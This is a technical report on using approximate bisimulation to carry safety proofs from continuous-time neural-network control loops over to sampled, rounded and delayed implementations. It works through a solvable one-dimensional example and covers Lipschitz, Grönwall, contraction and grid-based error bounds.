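# Approximate bisimulation as a safety check on the sampled implementation of neural-network controllers

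## What can change when a neural controller becomes a program?

A neural-network controller is a trained network that steers a physical system by turning measurements of it into commands, such as a steering angle or a turn rate. A safety proof for such a controller may describe an idealised system in which the network acts at every instant. Engineers deploy the controller as a program that reads its sensors at intervals, computes with rounded numbers and responds after a short delay, so the deployed system differs slightly from the one in the proof.

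Approximate bisimulation is one way to deal with the mismatch. It is a relation between two systems in which each can match the other's behaviour to within a stated tolerance. If the idealised system is proved safe with a margin larger than the tolerance, the deployed system is safe too. The relation comes from the study of hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete steps. *HpC* (2025), a paper on a formal language for describing such systems, calls it a bridge between the hybrid models of control theory and the discrete code of computer science.

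### Plant, network and loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. They model it with differential equations, which give the rate at which the plant's state (position, speed, heading and so on) changes for a given state and command. The plant and the controller form a closed loop, in which the state determines the command and the command changes the state. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control textbook's website, defines feedback as this mutual influence. If the cycle breaks, the system runs open loop. Feedback lets a controller correct for disturbances, but it also lets an error in one command affect later commands, because the wrong command changes the state from which the next one is computed.

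In a proof, a neural controller is a mathematical function. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) defines it as a map from states to actions. The network is usually built from ReLU units, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants and applies ReLU to the results. The last layer does the same without ReLU. Because ReLU is continuous and piecewise linear, every ReLU network is too, as *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) explains.

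How steep those pieces are matters a good deal. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, which Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, define as the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. A single ReLU has the constant 1, according to the table of activation functions in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), and the weights around it can push the constant of the whole network up or down. In a control loop, L converts an error in the state into an error in the command. If L is 2 and the controller works from a reading that is off by 0.05, its command is off by at most 0.1.

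### The specification, the sampled loop and the running code

In the continuous specification, the command at time t is the network's output for the state at time t. Hardly anyone builds such a controller. Banach, Zhu and colleagues (2011) point out in *Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step* that it would require analogue apparatus, but that engineers still like to model in continuous time because the discrete version of the same problem is always messier.

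Neural controllers add another reason to start from the continuous model. Most verification methods for neural loops assume a fixed control period and follow the loop one period at a time, adding some approximation error at each step. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that a higher control frequency shrinks the set of states these methods can verify as safe, even though it usually improves control. They instead took the limit of infinite frequency for a taxiing aircraft whose controller earlier work had modelled at one update per second. A proof at that limit does not depend on any clock rate, so it does not show how slow a real clock can be.

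The sampled loop has the same plant and network as before and differs only in timing. The controller reads the state at times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, where τ is the sampling period, and holds its output constant until the next reading, an arrangement called a zero-order hold. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, model neural controllers for robots this way, with a fixed control frequency and a plant that moves continuously. Bingöl (2026) notes in *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control*, a review of controllers with guaranteed deadlines, that the sampled loop "is not the continuous-time model of the proof". Stability then needs an explicit bound on the sampling period, rather than an assumption that the rate is "high enough".

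The running code is the sampled loop with the computer's actual arithmetic and timing. Four things change between the specification and the code.

A sampled controller gets no information about what happens between readings. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) studied a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replace more than two gigabytes of lookup tables. The controller picks one of five turn rates once a second. In their test case, the two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, so in a head-on encounter they close 1,300 feet between readings. The collision zone is a circle 1,000 feet across, so a collision could begin and end between two readings, and an analysis that checks only the reading times would miss it. Clavière and colleagues fault an earlier study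 of ACAS Xu for checking only those times.

Because the command is held between readings, its age grows from zero to τ before each update, so on average the plant responds to a state half a period old. This delay can be enough to lose a guarantee if the controller was designed with no slack. Liu and colleagues study control barrier functions, which stay non-negative as long as the state is safe, together with a condition on the command that keeps them non-negative. A held command can meet this condition at every reading and still let the state leave the safe region between readings, because the plant runs open loop until the next update. The severity of the problem depends on the sampling period, the speed of the dynamics and the steepness of the barrier. To prevent it, they tighten the condition by a margin that grows with the period and vanishes as the period goes to zero.

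Rounding restricts a continuous command to discrete steps. One controller in *Verse* (2026), a paper on verifying multi-agent systems, runs at 100 Hz and drives an actuator that moves only in steps of 0.05, so a small change in the reading either leaves the command unchanged or makes it jump.

Computing also takes time. In the ACAS Xu model, the command the controller computes from one reading takes effect only at the start of the next period. In *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System*, Abbasciano, Endrész and colleagues (2026) studied this delay in a Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. With one period of computing delay added to the hold, the average lag is one and a half periods, or 37.5 milliseconds at their 25-millisecond sampling period. Past a critical delay, no setting of their controller's gains keeps the pendulum upright.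 Rounding has a milder effect in the same system, causing small chaotic movements near the upright position.

### Two kinds of discretisation

People use the word "discretisation" for two operations that have little to do with each other physically.

One change is the sampling just described. The controller becomes discrete, but the plant stays continuous because it is a physical system, such as an aircraft or a pendulum. The time step is the sampling period τ.

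The other takes place entirely inside a computer. A program cannot follow a differential equation exactly, so it replaces the equation with a numerical scheme that advances in small steps. The simplest, Euler's method, multiplies the present rate of change by an integration step h and adds the result to the present state. Simulators, planners and some code-generation methods use such schemes. In *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP*, Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2016) start from a model in Hybrid CSP, a language that combines communicating programs with differential equations, and construct a second model with no continuous dynamics. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* (2024) extends the construction to C code. If the original model contains the plant, the numerical scheme replaces the plant's equations too.

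Numerical error and the effect of sampling also have different remedies. A smaller h or a better numerical scheme reduces numerical error without any change to the hardware. The effect of sampling remains even if every calculation is exact, and reducing it takes a faster controller or a different control law.

The controller's update interval and the numerical integration step are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same formula. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) holds the control constant for a fixed timestep and integrates numerically over the same timestep to get the next state, so one symbol stands for both. Shen and Chou use one interval for the controller's updates and another for the steps in which their software encloses the plant's motion, and the software bounds the numerical error of each step.

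ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe a taxiing aircraft's sideways position and heading with differential equations. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) uses the same steering law with discrete dynamics and a 1 Hz controller. A proof about the discrete dynamics covers the aircraft's state only once per second. At the continuous model's taxi speed of 5 metres per second, a real aircraft rolls 5 metres between those states.

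### A loop that can be solved exactly

Take a plant with a single state x and the equation

x′ = x + u,

where x′ is the rate of change of x and u is the command. Left alone (u = 0) the plant is unstable, and x doubles about every 0.69 seconds. The controller is a network with two ReLU units:

u = −2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x).

The identity ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z reduces the formula to u = −2x, so the Lipschitz constant is 2. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) uses the same identity to rearrange networks of this shape. A controller this simple does not need a network, but it lets us work out every quantity by hand.

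In the continuous specification, the command always equals −2x, so x′ = x − 2x = −x. The solution, x(t) = e^(−t) x(0), decays to zero from any initial state.

Now let the controller sample. Write x(k) for the state at the k-th reading. Until the next reading the command stays at −2x(k) and the plant follows x′ = x − 2x(k). After a time s the state is (2 − e^s) x(k), as one can check by differentiating, and at the next reading it is

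x(k+1) = (2 − e^τ) x(k).

The state shrinks from one reading to the next only if 2 − e^τ lies between −1 and 1, which requires τ to be below ln 3 (about 1.10). Up to ln 2 (about 0.69), the state approaches zero from one side. Between ln 2 and ln 3, it overshoots zero every period, by less each time. Beyond ln 3, the overshoots grow without limit. These differences come from the sampling period alone, since the weights and the plant stay the same.

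The distance between the two loops, when both start from x = 1, also has an exact value:

| Sampling period τ | Factor per period, 2 − e^τ | Largest distance from the continuous loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0037 |
| 0.1 | 0.895 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | −0.718 | 1.09 |
| 1.2 | −1.320 | grows without limit |

With τ = 0.1, the loops are 0.010 apart after one period. The distance peaks at just under 0.039 at t = 0.9, then shrinks because both states go to zero. The sampled loop is nearer to zero because its held command was computed when x was larger and is therefore slightly too strong.

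The sampled loop in the row for τ = 1.0 is stable and would pass a stability test, but it can still enter an unsafe state. Suppose that every state below −0.5 is unsafe. Starting from 1, the continuous loop never goes below zero, while the sampled loop is at −0.718 after one second.

The example also shows what goes wrong when someone confuses the two discretisations. If we simulate the plant with one Euler step per sampling period, so that h = τ, the next state is x + τ(x − 2x) = (1 − τ)x, which shrinks in size for every τ below 2. At τ = 1.5 the simulated state halves in size each period, while the physical state grows by a factor of about 2.5. The confusion would do no harm for the plant Bingöl works with, x′ = u with the command −gx for some gain g. The sampled loop there is x(k+1) = (1 − gτ) x(k), stable for τ below 2/g, and Euler's scheme gives exactly the same formula, but only because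 the plant's state does not change without a command.

A network with thousands of ReLU units and a nonlinear plant will generally not have an exact solution like these, so the distance can only be bounded, and the bound may be far larger than the true distance. Banach and colleagues calculated both the exact distance and a bound for a train that brakes with steadily increasing force, on a schedule that depends only on time. When the brakes hold each setting for one of N equal periods, the train stops short of the continuous stopping point by 1/(4N) of the stopping distance. For a train that takes 60 seconds to stop from 30 metres per second, with one brake setting per second, that is 5 metres in 1,200. The general theorem they apply to the same problem contains a factor that is exponential in the stopping time. With these figures, it gives a bound of about 10^26 metres, which is correct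 but too large to be useful.

In the network example with τ = 0.1, a proof that the continuous loop stays at least 0.05 away from every unsafe state would also establish that the sampled loop is safe, but a proof with a margin of 0.03 might not. For a real controller, the true distance between the two loops is unknown before deployment, so applying the proof to the sampled loop depends on whether a tolerance can be proved in advance and whether it is smaller than the safety margin.

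## What does approximate bisimulation guarantee?

Approximate bisimulation relaxes exact bisimulation, which computer scientists use to show that two discrete systems behave alike. It uses conditions on single steps to derive a tolerance that holds for every run. Testing cannot establish such a tolerance, because there are infinitely many runs.

### The matching game

Both relations compare transition systems. A transition system consists of states, some of them initial, and labelled steps between states. A label can stand for an action, an input or a length of time. An observation map specifies what an outsider can see in each state.

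Sampling the loop solved in the previous section once per period, τ = 0.1 seconds, gives two transition systems, the continuous specification and the sampled loop. In both, the state is a single number, the whole state is visible, and the only label is "one period". Each step multiplies the state by about 0.905 in the specification and by about 0.895 in the sampled loop.

Exact bisimulation can be described as a game between an attacker and a defender. They start from a pair of states, one in each system, with equal observations. In each round the attacker picks either system and takes any step in it. The defender must then take a step with the same label in the other system, so that the two new states also have equal observations. The two starting states are bisimilar if the defender can answer every step the attacker takes, however long the game lasts.

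The attacker may switch systems between rounds, so the defender can lose even when both systems have the same runs. *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems* (Girard, 2013) gives an example. A late-branching system outputs 0, then 1, then either 2 or 4. An early-branching system has two states that output 1, one leading only to 2 and the other only to 4. Both systems produce exactly the sequences 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 4. But the attacker can move the early-branching system to the state that leads only to 2, then switch to the late-branching system and step to 4, which the defender can answer only with 2.

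This strictness makes the comparison easier to compute. Girard points out that finding the run of one system that best approximates a given run of the other may require knowing all of the given run. The game requires only the current pair of states and the next step.

Requiring equal observations is too strict for physical quantities, though. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (2008) calls this requirement "quite strong" for systems whose observations have a distance between them. In the example, both loops start at 1 and show 0.905 and 0.895 one period later, so the defender loses in the first round. The defender would also lose in the first round if the sampled loop diverged, so exact bisimulation cannot distinguish this small difference from divergence.

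### A tolerance on observations

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, replaced equality with a bound on the distance. Let D be the deployed system and S the specification. A relation R between their states is an approximate bisimulation relation with tolerance ε if every pair (p, q) in R, with p from D and q from S, meets three conditions:

1. The observations of p and q are at most ε apart.
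2. For every step from p to some p′ in D, there is a step with the same label from q to some q′ in S such that (p′, q′) is in R.
3. For every step from q to some q′ in S, there is a step with the same label from p to some p′ in D such that (p′, q′) is in R.

D and S are approximately bisimilar with tolerance ε if such an R exists and pairs every initial state of each system with some initial state of the other. Setting ε to zero gives exact bisimulation.

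The closeness condition applies only to the outputs of the observation map. If the observation of an aircraft is its position, ε does not bound the difference in heading.

The matching conditions keep errors from building up, even though they do not mention ε. After each step the new pair must also lie in R, so R cannot contain a pair that starts within ε but later drifts further apart than that. For example, the states 1 in the continuous loop and 0.962 in the sampled one are 0.038 apart, which is within a tolerance of 0.039. One period later they are 0.044 apart, so no R with that tolerance can contain the original pair. If both loops start at 1, they stay within the tolerance, since the distance between them peaks just below 0.039.

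For deterministic systems, which have one initial state and at most one step per label from each state, Girard and Pappas prove that matching step by step gives the same distance as comparing whole runs. A fixed network controlling an undisturbed plant from a known starting state is deterministic in this sense. With wind, sensor noise or several possible starting states, the two distances can differ.

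For finite systems, a computer can find the largest R. It starts with all pairs of states whose observations are within ε, deletes every pair from which one system can take a step that the other cannot match while staying within the remaining pairs, and repeats until nothing changes. With real-valued states there are infinitely many pairs, so the deletion may never finish.

### Bisimulation functions

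For such systems Girard and Pappas use a bisimulation function, a number V(p, q) for each pair of states that acts as a witness for the relation. Writing d for the distance between observations and H for the observation maps, it has to satisfy

V(p, q) ≥ d(H(p), H(q)),

V(p, q) ≥ sup over steps p → p′ of (inf over steps q → q′ with the same label of V(p′, q′)),

and the second inequality again with the roles of D and S exchanged. In words, V is never smaller than the visible distance, and whatever step one system takes, the other has a matching step that leaves V no larger. (A technical condition on V ensures that a best matching step exists.) V resembles a Lyapunov function, the non-negative quantity that control engineers use to prove stability by showing that it does not increase as a system moves. A Lyapunov function usually depends on one state, and V depends on a pair.

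The pairs (p, q) with V(p, q) ≤ ε form an approximate bisimulation relation. The observations of p and q differ by at most ε because V is at least the distance between them, and matching steps stay in the relation because V does not increase. To get a tolerance for the two systems, we pair each initial state with the initial state of the other system that minimizes V, then take the largest of these minimum values.

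The example loop has a bisimulation function that we can check by hand. Let x be the continuous state and y the sampled one, and write a = e^(−τ) and b = 2 − e^τ for their factors per period. Try

V = |x − y| + c |x|, with c = e^τ − 1.

After one period the difference is ax − by = b(x − y) + (a − b)x, so the new value of V is at most b|x − y| + (a − b + ca)|x|. With this choice of c, the coefficient of |x| equals c. Since b is below 1, V cannot increase.

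If both loops start from the same state between −1 and 1, V starts at no more than c, which is 0.105 for τ = 0.1. This is a valid tolerance, but it is almost three times the true distance. A safety margin of 0.05 is enough for this loop, but that can't be proved with this choice of V. Girard and Pappas prove that a smallest bisimulation function exists. Here it is the largest distance between the two loops from now on, so computing it amounts to solving the loops. Good functions are easier to find for incrementally stable systems, in which any two trajectories approach each other.

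### A tolerance on timing

If labels are durations, the conditions above let a 0.1-second step match only another step of exactly 0.1 seconds. Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems*, relaxed this because of cases such as random communication delays between distant subsystems. They defined a distance on labels too, and let a step match any step whose label is close enough. Their tolerances are ε for labels and δ for observations, but this report uses h for labels and keeps ε for observations. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) similarly allows a mismatch between the inputs of the two systems, and its relation reduces to Girard and Pappas's when that mismatch is zero.

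Yan and colleagues adapted the idea to Hybrid CSP, where a step is either a delay or a discrete action such as sending a value. The distance between two delays d and d′ is |d − d′|, and the distance between a delay and a discrete action is infinite. A step may also match another step that has internal actions, such as assignments, before and after it. In their definition, any two discrete actions are at distance zero, even if they use different channels. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes* tightens this definition by giving distance zero only to identical labels.

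Neither version bounds the total timing error, because h applies to each step separately. Suppose one program sends a command every second, and another sends the same commands every 1.01 seconds. If the observation contains no clock, they are approximately bisimilar with h = 0.01 seconds and ε = 0. Yet the slower program sends its 3,600th command 36 seconds late. In general, the n-th event can be late by nh.

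This can happen even though Yan and colleagues' transition systems merge consecutive delays into a single longer delay, so that h covers a whole uninterrupted wait however finely one divides it. The merging stops at every discrete action, and a sampled controller performs one in every period.

Chatterjee and Prabhu (2012), in *Quantitative Timed Simulation Functions and Refinement Metrics for Timed Systems*, measure timing from the start of the run instead. They describe two timed automata whose n-th events are n time units apart, so the largest mismatch over the run is infinite even though the mismatch grows by only one unit per event.

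Another way to catch the drift is to make the time part of the observation. *Bounding Errors Due to Switching Delays in Incrementally Stable Switched Systems* (Kido, Sedwards and Hasuo, 2017) does this for controllers that switch a plant between a finite number of modes. The k-th switch should come at time kτ and may come up to δ₀ late. If a switch comes later than that, or the modes differ, the distance between the two observations is infinite, so no finite ε can bound it. As a realistic example, the paper mentions cars with switching periods of 4 to 8 milliseconds and network jitter of at most 120 microseconds.

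The model fits a controller that reads its sensors on a fixed schedule. If the controller instead waits a fixed time after each computation before reading them again, every delay shifts all later readings and the model no longer fits.

*Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015) compares pairs of systems using the Skorokhod metric, which also covers the whole run. Computing the metric involves shifting the time points of one trace to align it with the other. The distance accounts for both the largest shift and the remaining difference in values.

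### Why safety carries over

A system's reachable set is the set of all observations it can produce from its initial states. The system is safe if this set contains no unsafe observation. Suppose that D and S are approximately bisimilar with tolerance ε, and take any observation that D can produce.

1. D produces it at the end of some run p₀, p₁, …, pₙ that begins in an initial state.
2. R pairs p₀ with an initial state q₀ of S.
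3. S has a step from q₀ that matches the step from p₀ to p₁. It leads to a state q₁, and (p₁, q₁) is in R. Repeating this n times gives a run of S that ends in a state qₙ, with (pₙ, qₙ) in R.
4. By the closeness condition, the observations of pₙ and qₙ are at most ε apart.

So every observation D can produce lies within ε of one that S can produce. Suppose every reachable observation of S is more than ε from every unsafe one. By the triangle inequality, the distance from an observation of D to an unsafe one is more than ε − ε = 0, so D never produces an unsafe observation.

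The argument holds for any number of steps and does not use the labels, so it holds for any time tolerance. The drift of 36 seconds an hour therefore does not compromise safety as long as the unsafe set is fixed. The drift does matter for a deadline, or for a moving obstacle whose position is not part of the observation.

As Julius and colleagues note, the bound can be tighter when the states being compared need not occur at the same time. For example, starting from 1, the continuous loop and the sampled loop with τ = 0.1 both pass through every value between 1 and 0. Their reachable sets over continuous time are therefore the same, even though their states differ by up to 0.039 at the same moment.

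Yan and colleagues applied the theorem to a water tank whose level has to stay between 3.3 and 6.6. They computed the reachable set of a discretised model and widened it by ε to cover the original. With ε = 0.2, the widened range was 3.21 to 6.7, which extends past both limits and so doesn't prove that the original is safe. With ε = 0.05, the discretised level stayed between 3.43 and 6.46, so the original level stays between 3.38 and 6.51, within the limits.

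The proof doesn't use condition 3 or the requirement that every initial state of S has a partner in D. Approximate simulation, the one-way relation that omits both, is therefore enough for safety, provided that the verified system matches every step of the deployed one.

The two-way relation still has two advantages. If the specification permits a robot both to stand still and to move, a robot that never leaves its charging station may satisfy the one-way relation, but condition 3 rules it out. The two-way relation also lets us transfer a result proved for either system to the other. Yan and colleagues verified the discretised tank and drew a conclusion about the continuous one, whereas someone who generates code from a verified model needs to go from the continuous system to the discretised one.

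Unless the labels record the wind disturbance, the specification may match a step of the deployed aircraft in one gust with a step in a different gust. This is harmless for safety, because the proof about the specification covers every gust, but it can mislead someone who is still designing a controller, because the controller cannot choose the gust. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* therefore recommends a variant, the alternating relation, for design, and notes that verification mainly uses the ordinary one. The ordinary relation is enough for a trained network because its commands are already determined.

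### Adding tolerances along a chain

Going from the specification to the running code is often easier in several stages than in one. If systems A and B are approximately bisimilar with tolerance ε₁, and B and C with tolerance ε₂, then A and C are approximately bisimilar with tolerance ε₁ + ε₂. The proof relates a state of A to a state of C whenever some state of B is related to both. Each step of A has a match in B, which has a match in C, and by the triangle inequality the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the two tolerances. Julius and colleagues show that tolerances on labels add in the same way.

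Kido and colleagues use such a chain to design a controller. They relate the plant with late switching to one with punctual switching, within a tolerance of ε₁, and the punctual plant to a finite model, within a tolerance of ε₂. A controller designed on the finite model then works on the late-switching plant with tolerance ε₁ + ε₂. The C code generator also works in two stages, first turning the Hybrid CSP model into a discretised version and then turning that into C. The second stage is an exact bisimulation, so it adds nothing to ε.

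The sum of the links' tolerances must stay within the safety margin. In the example loop, sampling at τ = 0.1 uses up to 0.039 of a margin of 0.05, which leaves about 0.011 for rounding, late outputs and all other sources of error. Each link must compare two complete closed loops, because feedback carries an error in the network's output into later commands. An output error of 0.01 therefore does not by itself establish a link with tolerance 0.01.

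### What does not carry over

Approximate bisimulation cannot guarantee that a property carries over to the sampled loop if the continuous loop satisfies it without a margin. Starting from 1, for example, the continuous loop stays positive but gets arbitrarily close to zero. If negative states are unsafe, no positive tolerance is small enough to prove the sampled loop safe, even though it also stays positive with τ = 0.1.

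Girard and Pappas ran into a milder form of this problem with a linear system of 100 state variables. They replaced it with smaller systems and used bisimulation functions to bound the error. A six-variable version took less than a second to analyse, but its tolerance was too large for the available margin. A ten-variable version took about four seconds and proved the original safe. Computing the original's reachable set directly took 51 seconds.

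Exact convergence does not carry over either. If the specification settles at zero, the relation guarantees only that the implementation ends up within roughly ε of zero, where it may oscillate forever. For example, rounding causes small chaotic movements in an upright pendulum.

*Stability Preserving Simulations and Bisimulations for Hybrid Systems* (2015) shows that even exact bisimulation, where the tolerance is zero, does not preserve stability with respect to a reference trajectory. Some stronger versions with continuity constraints do not preserve it either. Stability requires that trajectories of a system that start close together stay close, but a bisimulation can pair neighbouring states in one system with states far apart in the other. The paper adds uniform continuity conditions that limit how far apart those states can be, and shows that stability is then preserved.

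Finally, the guarantee covers only the moments at which the transition system has a state. With one step per sampling period, as in the example, it doesn't cover the time between readings. If the observation changes at a rate of at most v, it is always within vτ/2 of its value at the nearest reading, so safety between readings can be proved by requiring a margin of more than ε + vτ/2 at the readings. For the two head-on aircraft in the ACAS Xu test case, vτ/2 is 650 feet, so the proof would have to keep them more than 650 feet plus ε outside a collision circle with a radius of 500 feet.

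*Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) takes a similar approach to more complicated requirements, such as visiting one region and then another. It labels a state with a property only if all states within a given distance also have that property. If that distance is large enough, a requirement that holds at the sampled moments also holds between them.

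When Girard and Pappas turn a differential equation into a transition system, they allow steps of every duration, so the relation covers every moment, with no gap between readings. But the matching conditions must then hold for every duration, even those that end before the next reading, when the sampled loop is still acting on an old command.

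## How far can the sampled loop drift from the continuous one?

The plant can move only a limited distance in one sampling period, so the command that the sampled loop holds can be wrong by only a limited amount. This bounds the distance between the two loops, but how useful the bound is depends on whether errors then grow or shrink. The most pessimistic assumption is that every error grows as fast as the equations allow. A proof that errors die out instead makes the bound much smaller and valid for all time.

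### A bound from Lipschitz constants

Write x for the state of the continuous loop, y for the state of the sampled loop and y(k) for the sampled loop's latest reading. Both loops start from the same state. If the plant's equation is x′ = f(x, u) and the network computes u = κ(x), then

x′ = f(x, κ(x)) and y′ = f(y, κ(y(k))).

Let Lₓ and Lᵤ be the Lipschitz constants of f with respect to the state and the command, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the network. Let d be the distance between x and y, and let m be the maximum distance between the sampled state and its most recent reading. Deriving the bound then takes four steps.

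1. The two rates of change differ by at most Lₓ d + Lᵤ L ‖x − y(k)‖.
2. By the triangle inequality, ‖x − y(k)‖ is at most d + m.
3. So d grows at a rate of at most K d + Lᵤ L m, where K = Lₓ + Lᵤ L.
4. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about quantities whose growth depends on their own size, turns this into a bound on d itself:

d(t) ≤ (Lᵤ L m / K) (e^(Kt) − 1).

At any fixed time, the bound goes to zero with the sampling period, because m does. So if the continuous loop is safe with some margin over a finite time, the sampled loop is also safe over that time when the sampling period is short enough.

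Step 2 risks being circular, because m depends on how fast the sampled loop moves, and we are trying to establish how that loop behaves. One way to avoid this is to choose a region, compute m and the Lipschitz constants for it, and check that the resulting bound keeps the sampled loop strictly inside the region. The state moves continuously, so it cannot leave the region without first violating the bound.

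In the running example (x′ = x + u with the command −2x), Lₓ and Lᵤ are both 1 and L is 2, so K is 3. With τ = 0.1 and starting states between −1 and 1, the sampled state moves by at most e^0.1 − 1 = 0.105 in a period. The bound is

d(t) ≤ 0.070 (e^(3t) − 1),

which is 1.34 after one second and 28 after two. The true distance never reaches 0.039. After about 0.9 seconds the bound is already above 1, which is further apart than the two loops could ever be, because both shrink towards zero from the same side.

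Sampling faster tightens this bound, but it is practical only over short time spans. Proving with this bound that the distance stays within a margin of 0.05 requires a sampling period of about 4 milliseconds for a one-second run and about 7 femtoseconds for a ten-second run.

Most of the excess comes from ignoring signs. The plant pushes the state away from zero with strength 1 and the network pulls it back with strength 2. The net effect is a pull of strength 1, but K adds the two strengths. Taking the Lipschitz constant of the whole closed loop, x′ = −x, avoids this addition. That constant is 1, which lowers the bound to 0.36 at one second and 1.34 at two. The bound still grows exponentially over time because a Lipschitz constant is never negative, so it does not show whether the loop pulls states together or pushes them apart.

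### When the gap really does grow

For their braking train, Banach and colleagues use a theorem of the same family. It compares two runs of one plant from the same starting state, under two command signals u and û:

largest distance ≤ e^(LₓT) · Lᵤ √T · ‖u − û‖₂.

Here T is the length of the run, and ‖u − û‖₂ is the square root of the integrated squared difference between the commands. For the train, Lₓ and Lᵤ are both 1. The held braking command changes in steps and never differs from the continuous command by more than the height of one step, so the bound comes to e^T · T times that height. The bound for the 60-second stop is so large because of the factor e^T.

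The train's brakes follow a fixed schedule, so the difference between the two commands is known in advance. In a feedback loop the commands also differ because the states already differ, which is why the network's constant L appears in the growth rate K above.

Banach and colleagues wanted to use their bound within refinement, a method in which engineers replace an abstract model with more and more concrete ones and prove each replacement correct. Proofs in both refinement and approximate bisimulation assume a relation between two models before a step and must show that it still holds afterwards. But the actual gap between the two models of the train grows while it brakes, so for any ε, states within ε of each other before a step may be further apart than ε after it.

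They therefore used retrenchment, a weaker notion that allows different relations before and after the step. Before braking, the two states are equal and the commands differ by at most a stated amount. After braking, the states differ by at most the exponential bound. The manoeuvre counts as one step, though the bound also holds throughout it. Ordinary refinement can then connect the continuous model to the requirements above it, and the sampled model to the brake actuators below.

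This is a fair way to record a growing gap, but it does not work for a loop that runs indefinitely, because a second manoeuvre would begin with the two states already apart and the "before" relation requires them to be equal.

### Incremental stability

A constant tolerance can last indefinitely if the loop pulls neighbouring states together. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, state the property as follows. Take any two starting states and apply the same command signal to both. The system is incrementally stable if

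‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, t)

for some function β that increases with the initial distance and falls to zero as time passes. A stronger version, incremental input-to-state stability, allows the two command signals to differ and adds a term γ(largest difference between the commands) to the right-hand side. The function γ is zero when the commands agree.

Ordinary stability is about the distance from a state to an equilibrium, whereas incremental stability is about the distance between any two trajectories. Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, give an example of a system that has the first property without the second. At each step x becomes x/2 and y becomes y/2 + x²/2. Every trajectory goes to zero. But if two states differ only in x, and x is above 2, they are further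 apart after one step than before it. The larger x is, the more they separate, so no single β covers the whole plane. (On a bounded region the separation is limited and temporary, and a suitable β exists.)

The usual way to prove incremental stability is to find a Lyapunov function of two states that decreases whenever both states move under the same command. Such a function is very close to a bisimulation function, which is why bisimulation functions are easier to find for incrementally stable systems.

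Now suppose that the continuous closed loop contracts at a rate λ, so that the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). For a neural loop someone has to prove this first. The sampled loop then behaves like the continuous loop with a disturbance of size at most Lᵤ L m, the effect of the old command. The disturbance pushes the two loops apart while the contraction pulls them together:

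d′ ≤ −λ d + Lᵤ L m.

Once d reaches Lᵤ L m / λ, the right-hand side is zero and d cannot grow further, so that value is a tolerance that holds for all time.

The example loop contracts at the rate λ = 1, and the disturbance is at most 2 × 0.105, so the tolerance is 0.21.

| | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance (largest, starts in [−1, 1]) | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.039 |
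| Contraction bound | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Grönwall bound with K = 3 | 1.34 | 28 | none |

The contraction bound is still more than five times the true distance because it uses the largest possible error in the held command throughout, although that error shrinks along with the state. The bisimulation function found earlier for this loop accounts for the shrinking and gives a bound of 0.105. That bound holds only at the readings, while the contraction bound also holds between them.

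With a safety margin of 0.05, the contraction bound proves the example loop safe for sampling periods up to about 25 milliseconds. The true distance between the sampled and continuous loops stays within the margin up to about 125 milliseconds, so an engineer who relies on the bound needs hardware that can run the controller five times as often as necessary.

The closed loop has to contract here. The plant alone is unstable, and the network makes the combination incrementally stable.

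### Finite models and the grid inequality

Incremental stability also makes it possible to replace an infinite-state system with a finite-state one, which a computer can search exhaustively. Pola and colleagues build such a model, which they call a symbolic model, by placing a grid over the state space. From each grid point, they apply a command for one period τ, calculate where the system ends up, and move to a nearby grid point. Commands also come from a grid.

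Let Δ be the spacing of the state grid and μ the spacing of the command grid. If the plant is incrementally input-to-state stable and every command is held for a full period, the plant observed once per period and the symbolic model are approximately bisimilar with tolerance ε whenever

β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + Δ/2 ≤ ε.

The proof takes R to be the set of all pairs of states at most ε apart, and follows one such pair for one period. The plant's contraction brings the states to within β(ε, τ) of each other. Replacing the command with the nearest one on the grid adds at most γ(μ), and rounding the final state to the grid adds at most Δ/2. If the sum is no more than ε, the new pair is also in R. The definition lets the labels of matching steps differ. If a program computes the trajectories with a numerical error of at most ν, the theorem still holds provided the computed end point lies within Δ/2 −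 ν of the grid point.

A second version of the theorem allows commands to vary within a period and needs only the weaker form of incremental stability. μ then replaces γ(μ) in the inequality, where μ is the precision with which the model covers the states reachable in one period. That model is harder to construct because it requires computing those reachable states.

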